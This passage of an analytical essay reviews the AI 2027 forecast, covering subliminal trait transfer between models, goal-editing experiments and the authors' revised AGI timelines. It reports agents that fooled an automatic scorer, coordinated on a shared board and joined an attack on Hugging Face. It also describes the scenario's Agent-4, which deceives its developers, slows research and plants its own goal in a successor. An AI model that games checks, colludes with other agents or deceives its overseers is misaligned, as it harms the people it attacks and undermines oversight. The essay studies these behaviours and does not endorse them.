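Later work has confirmed subliminal learning but found limits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls the effect brittle. It measured how 30 traits influence one another and found clusters of related ones, so a student may acquire a related trait along with the teacher's, or instead of it.

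*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* makes a stronger claim in its title. LoRA adds small, low-rank updates to a model and takes less compute than training all of its weights. If the effect depends on LoRA, it may not appear when leading companies train their main models, since they presumably train all the weights. The original experiments with OpenAI's models don't settle whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't say how its fine-tuning service works.

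A liking for whales is also very different from a goal. A student model that names whales when asked for its favorite animal might never act in their favor, especially if doing so made it worse at its task.

A model may also be able to pass on a trait through the grades it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, which were scored by a judge model with a hidden trait. The student still acquired the trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between the scores of judges with and without the trait. The paper claims to be the first demonstration of this and came out only in October 2026, so it needs replicating. If the result replicates, the battery agent could influence a new model just by grading its reports, even if every grade looked reasonable.

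Given these results, traits could easily pass by accident from Agent-3 to Agent-4, which starts as a copy of Agent-3. But in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has a significantly different architecture, which would remove the shared starting point. In real companies, accidental inheritance is also most likely between versions of one base model, and a newly pretrained base model would probably weaken or end it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* leaves transfer between different models to future work.

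### Did the July agents share a goal?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skills began to coordinate through a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

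A shared objective explains much of this. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so these agents could pass only by fooling the automatic scorer, whether or not they shared any other aim. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that wrote about altering records of their work were trying to trick the scorer, not people. The agents also gave one another assignments, which the recipients may have treated as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations.

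Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. Coordinators looked for agents that were almost out of budget, so many of these volunteers had little to lose, but they had nothing to gain either. The investigators attribute their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, so those copies could have got this inclination from their shared weights.

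The board also kept the project going as agents came and went. The agent that started the project gave a newer agent a file on its progress, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others. The goal passed between copies through text alone. But the goal was to beat one scorer, which would mean little to an agent outside the test.

On balance, the incident seems to have come from a shared task and a shared readiness to cooperate. The investigators, who relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, warn that this may have made the group look more coordinated than it was. A useful experiment would be to give copies of the same model solvable tasks and access to a similar board in a sealed simulation. If they still gave up their own scores to help the others, the impossible tasks wouldn't explain the behavior.

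The willingness to sacrifice single runs resembles that of Agent-4, whose copies don't mind being shut down. But the copies as a collective would want to survive and gain influence whatever task OpenBrain gave them.

### Lifland on what AIs will want

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AXRP's August 2026 interview, Lifland said the team arrived at Agent-4's goals by working out on a whiteboard what the AI would be trying to do at each point in the story. Between its early flattery and its later deception, the AI has drives that its developers notice but only partly train out.

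The team also tried to explain how a mixture of drives could become a stable aim. In their account, the AI becomes capable enough to reflect on its competing drives, much as people do in philosophy, and looks for a framework that reconciles them.

Lifland acknowledged that this has little support. He said he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well, and that the story's pessimism probably reflected the team's median view when they started. Kokotajlo expected an aligned AI to follow its written Spec, whereas Lifland leaned toward it following the goals its developers intended. To forecast this better, Lifland would like to list the goals that a particular training process could produce, then estimate how strongly each test or correction selects among them. He thinks the estimation is the hard part, and doesn't yet have a good way to do it.

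### Could an AI align its successor?

Filan, the interviewer, objected that if people find it hard to align an AI smarter than themselves, Agent-4 should find it hard too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably related but offered several reasons why Agent-4 might succeed.

He was most confident about the amount of effort, guessing that Agent-4's copies would put at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers, after adjusting for quality. Agent-4 also holds back some capabilities research to give itself more time.

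Copying a goal may also be easier than instilling a new one, because training has already produced Agent-4's goals once and similar training might produce them again. Filan pointed out that some goals refer to whoever has them. If Agent-4 wants power for itself and Agent-5 acquires the same drive, Agent-5 will want power for Agent-5, which might leave Agent-4 with less. In the story, Agent-5's goal avoids this problem by referring to Agent-4 by name. Subliminal learning somewhat supports the copying argument when the two models share a base, but provides very little support when the successor has a new architecture.

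Lifland also mentioned the argument that an AI that changes itself gradually could check after every step that its goals were still intact, though he wasn't sure this applied to the story. Filan replied that developers usually start a new, larger network from scratch, though they might find a way to build it around the old one.

The race ending of AI 2027 comes close to this last idea. Agent-4 learns to interpret tiny networks, applies the methods to larger ones, then works out how its own circuits function and rewrites much of its weights as readable code, producing Agent-5. Agent-4 could then place a goal in its successor directly, without relying on data or grades. Present systems are far from being able to do this. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced known faults in other models, but they could test whether a fault remained. Agent-4 would need an equally good test of whether Agent-5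 shared its goal.

### Editing the goal away

The best reason to think present systems lack an aim like Agent-4's is that people can replace their goals by editing text. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason first.

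Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. The researchers had assigned that goal too, and the record of 15 quarters spent on it was still in the context, so this persistence isn't clear evidence that the goal had taken hold. Whether or not a model switched goals, it was following some of the text in its context. Models very rarely mixed the two goals.

This evidence has a serious gap, because Agent-4 also does most of its tasks as instructed. An AI with a hidden goal could still trade stocks as instructed in a simulation that gave it no way to advance that goal. A stronger test would assign the model many different goals and check whether its errors and rule violations consistently favor the same things. The programming agents did show such a bias, but mostly toward privacy and security, values that developers want their models to have.

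Menon and colleagues point out that poor persistence currently provides some protection, since an agent that can't hold on to a goal for long can't carry out a long deception either. But companies have strong commercial reasons to make agents more persistent. An agent that can keep working on a question about batteries through a month of distractions would be more useful, and if training had given it an unintended goal, it would probably pursue that more persistently too.

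## How the authors revised their forecasts from July 2025 to late 2026

When Kokotajlo and Lifland published AI 2027, they already expected AGI somewhat later than the scenario showed. By AGI they mean an AI that can match or beat leading human experts in almost every kind of intellectual work. In the second half of 2025 they moved their estimates later, and in 2026 they moved them part of the way back.

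The table shows the dates by which each of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years that both men announced in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
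| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 | Corrections to their model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario (Kokotajlo), early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Forecasts made with the finished model |
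| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Over the whole year, Kokotajlo's median moved about one year later and Lifland's about two.

### Longer timelines in 2025

In mid-2025 an outside critic found mistakes in the authors' model for forecasting a superhuman coder. They paid him a $500 bounty and agreed to fix most of the problems, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The July revision made the median about a year and a half later. Lifland also accounted for the slowdown METR found in its trial of AI coding tools.

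In December 2025, the authors replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The authors' own medians moved less. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own median was 2030. He had added time for undiscovered mistakes, some of which the critic later found.

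Several news articles made the delay look larger than it was, because they compared 2027, the year the authors thought most likely, with a new median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years.

### Continual learning in the December model

The December model gives no separate dates for continual learning, neuralese or better memory. It tracks *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train the leading model, multiplied by a factor for how much more efficient algorithms and data have become. *AI 2027* counted new paradigms as algorithmic progress. If the December model does too, a breakthrough in continual learning would appear in it only as an increase in effective compute.

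The model then asks how much effective compute it takes to reach the *Automated Coder*, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the December version, the authors answered this using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. A forecaster who thinks that AIs lack some essential ability can require a longer horizon. But this doesn't add much time. If the horizon doubles every four months, raising the requirement from one year to three adds

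$$4 \times \log_2 3 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

and it could easily take longer than that to invent a good method of continual learning.

The shape of the trend matters more. Lifland told AXRP that he gives about 90% to a trend in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Suppose that effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fraction $d$ of the time of the previous one. All the doublings together, however many there are, take

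$$\frac{4}{1-d} \text{ months}$$

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if $d = 0.9$, but after 400 months, or about 33 years, if $d = 0.99$. So a small difference in $d$, which nobody can measure well yet, can change the forecast by decades if the required horizon is very long.

Lifland expects faster doublings because long tasks mostly need the same general skills, such as making plans and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one minute to five may require many. Patel's argument about learning on the job suggests an exception, because an AI may have to learn a lot during a six-month task but not during a five-minute one. If Patel is right, the doublings could become harder at around the lengths where Lifland thinks they become easier.

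Another part of the model spreads coding tasks over a range of difficulty. AIs might not automate a few tasks that need continual learning until well after the rest. However, the authors set it up so that AIs eventually automate every task, because they think a permanent human advantage in coding is unrealistic.

Kokotajlo doesn't worry much about such gaps because he thinks predictions of deep learning hitting a wall have a terrible track record, as he said in a July 2026 interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox. That is a good argument against a permanent barrier, but a much weaker one about whether a company will have daily weight updates by January 2027, since a barrier that eventually falls could still last three more years.

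### How the authors got 65%

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland published grades for the scenario's 2025 predictions. They gave each of 15 numerical predictions a *pace of progress*, the ratio of real progress to the progress the scenario depicted. They concluded that real progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Two examples show roughly how such a ratio works, though the authors' own figures may differ. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points compared with the predicted 13, or 19%. The scenario's leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, which gives 33%. But its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of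 the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where the authors work, then averaged these grades in two ways. Grouping the predictions into categories first gave averages from 58% to 66%, depending on how the categories were averaged. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

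An invented set of grades shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that all seven predictions about computing power are at 90%, and that four other categories have two predictions each:

| Category | First prediction | Second prediction | Category average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (seven predictions) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 55% |
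| D | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The five categories have a mean of 62% and a median of 55%. The 15 predictions have a mean of 71% and a median of 90%. Depending on which median they used, someone could report that progress was at about half speed or almost on schedule.

The authors preferred to average the categories because they were mainly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power would make an AI, and they could observe capabilities directly. This is sensible for forecasting capabilities, but neither average is much evidence about memory, continual learning or latent reasoning. The graded numbers covered things such as computing power, benchmarks, revenue and the speedup of research. Of these, only the speedup bears directly on one of the four mechanisms, AI-driven training.

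A single grade can also change a lot depending on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error. The choice will matter even more at the end of 2026, when the old model's trajectory reaches a horizon of about three working weeks and a similar trajectory from the new model reaches about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

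### Shorter timelines in 2026

Two months after the grading, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks, on which the time horizon was growing faster. New results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

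Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By the earlier calculation, that change accounts for about six months, or a third of his total revision. He also gave some weight to the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents, and a little to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated AI research was close.

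In July, the authors raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The increase since February isn't a reliable measure of how much AI progress sped up, because the authors also changed which predictions they counted. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including SWE-bench, which had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It isn't obvious whether the two changes together raised or lowered the average.

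The August revision also added a new way to predict the Automated Coder, based on *coding uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the authors track the uplift minus 1. If this doubles every $D$ months, the time left until the Automated Coder is

$$t = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

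where $U_{\text{now}}$ is the present uplift and $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. These give about 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to May 2028.

Raising the uplift assumed at the milestone from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by less than four months. This low sensitivity is an advantage over using time horizons, because forecasters disagree widely about what horizon an Automated Coder would need. But the present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a more recent METR study, as something like a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff had reported 4. With his other estimates unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the milestone in April 2030, and 4 puts it in September 2027.

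The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far above its long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time isn't affected if Anthropic's staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but it would be if their enthusiasm had grown as the models improved.

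The authors also made a forecast from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously picked numbers that fitted their existing views. Overall, their forecasts became only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with them, thought its results were too confident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

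Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automating AI research was the end of 2028, according to the July interview. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder because it also includes the parts of research that aren't coding.

### The scenario's dates at a slower pace

If events happen at a constant fraction $p$ of the scenario's speed, an event that it places $m$ months after its publication in April 2025 happens $m/p$ months after publication. The scenario has daily updates to Agent-2 starting after 21 months, so at 65% of that speed they would start after 32 months, in December 2027. The table gives results for some other mechanisms, rounded to the nearest month.

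| Claim | Scenario | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weight updates | January 2027 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Neuralese and vector memory | March 2027 | March 2028 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| Continuous training replaces giant runs | June 2027 | August 2028 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| Agent-4 gives Agent-5 its goal | November 2027 | April 2029 | September 2028 | February 2028 |

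Some of these dates may be too early, because growth in computing power and staff will probably slow. Assuming a constant 65% pace, the authors calculated that AI would go from full coding automation in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth, those dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors use the 75% figure to get mid-2027 for the Automated Coder. Applying the same figure to the scenario's March 2027 date for a superhuman coder gives November 2027, probably later because the Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone. If the scenario's AIs reach that easier milestone around January 2027, the same calculation gives August 2027.

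A development still counts as late if it misses its original date, even if it meets the stretched one. For example, if a leading company starts daily updates in December 2027, that will fit a 65% pace exactly but be 11 months later than originally predicted.

The mechanisms may also fall behind schedule at a different rate from the graded numbers. Revenue and time horizons grow fairly smoothly, so a percentage describes their progress fairly well, but a mechanism can be absent for years and then appear within a month. Shared agent memory needed little more than ordinary software, and it arrived in text form about a year before the scenario's vector banks. Daily weight updates need quick feedback and quick safety tests. A company can have the feedback without the tests, and higher benchmark scores won't necessarily make the tests faster.

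In the scenario, thousands of Agent-2 copies help to find neuralese. The real speedup of research is one of the measures furthest behind, so neuralese could slip by more than 35%. Companies could also choose not to use it even if it works. OpenAI reportedly limited the loops in its models to keep their reasoning legible. The authors clarified in August that their forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate delay of this kind wouldn't count against the forecasts, though neuralese would still arrive late.

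The Metaculus median for a public neuralese model is 1 December 2027, which falls between the 75% and 65% dates. This is at most mild support for a delay of that size because there were so few forecasters.

### Have the authors redated the mechanisms?

The authors have kept revising their view of AI-driven training because the speedup of research is an input to their forecasts. They have said much less about memory, continual learning and latent reasoning. In the February grading, they judged correct the claim that companies frequently update their models. Their April and August 2026 updates give no new date for daily weight updates, neuralese or vector memory.

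Until August, the model left out the time it takes to retrain an AI with newly discovered algorithms. Including that time made the predicted rise to superintelligence somewhat slower. If real companies can't give up giant training runs the way OpenBrain does, and still have to train a new AI to benefit from most discoveries, the weeks or months each run takes will limit how fast one generation can improve the next.

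On AI-driven training, Lifland thought a shortage of good data could delay progress a little, mainly if developers can't rely fully on AI-generated data. Halstead pointed to early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas were promising. A program could check the answers in those tests, which makes them easier than the open-ended projects on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed, though those agents used an older model.

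The team's main work of the year was a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow down research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The six authors, who include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, call it a recommendation and not a prediction, so its dates can't replace the ones in *AI 2027*. Its one relevant forecast is that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, more than two years later than in *AI 2027*.

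In late November 2026, the August forecasts were still the most recent on AI Futures Project's blog. Its latest post was Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, four weeks after OpenAI began to release Astra. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander commented elsewhere on how dangerous Astra's loops might be and whether they amounted to neuralese, but neither is known to have proposed a new date.

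### Other people's scorecards

Outsiders began assessing the scenario within months. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a forum post from mid-July, found that real agents were behind those in the scenario. The post appeared three and a half months after the scenario was published, about 13% of the way to the scenario's June 2027, so it was an early warning about one group of predictions and not much of a test of the whole forecast.

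An independent tracker has followed 53 of the predictions for longer. AI agents collect the evidence, and the person who runs the tracker, who has no connection to the authors, approves each change of status. In April 2026 the results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. The share rises to 61% without the nine predictions that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the emerging ones as well. These shares aren't comparable to the authors' 65% because they count predictions and don't measure speed, so a prediction that came true a year late would still be marked as confirmed.

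The tracker found that most of the capability predictions were behind schedule, while many of those about safety, security and governance were on time or early. Its clearest example was Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human help. The scenario had given this kind of hacking ability to Agent-2 in early 2027. The forecasting company FutureSearch also compared Mythos Preview to Agent-2 in a retrospective on the scenario's first year.

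The comparison works for hacking, but not for the way Agent-2 learns, since nothing public suggests that Anthropic updates Mythos Preview's weights every day.
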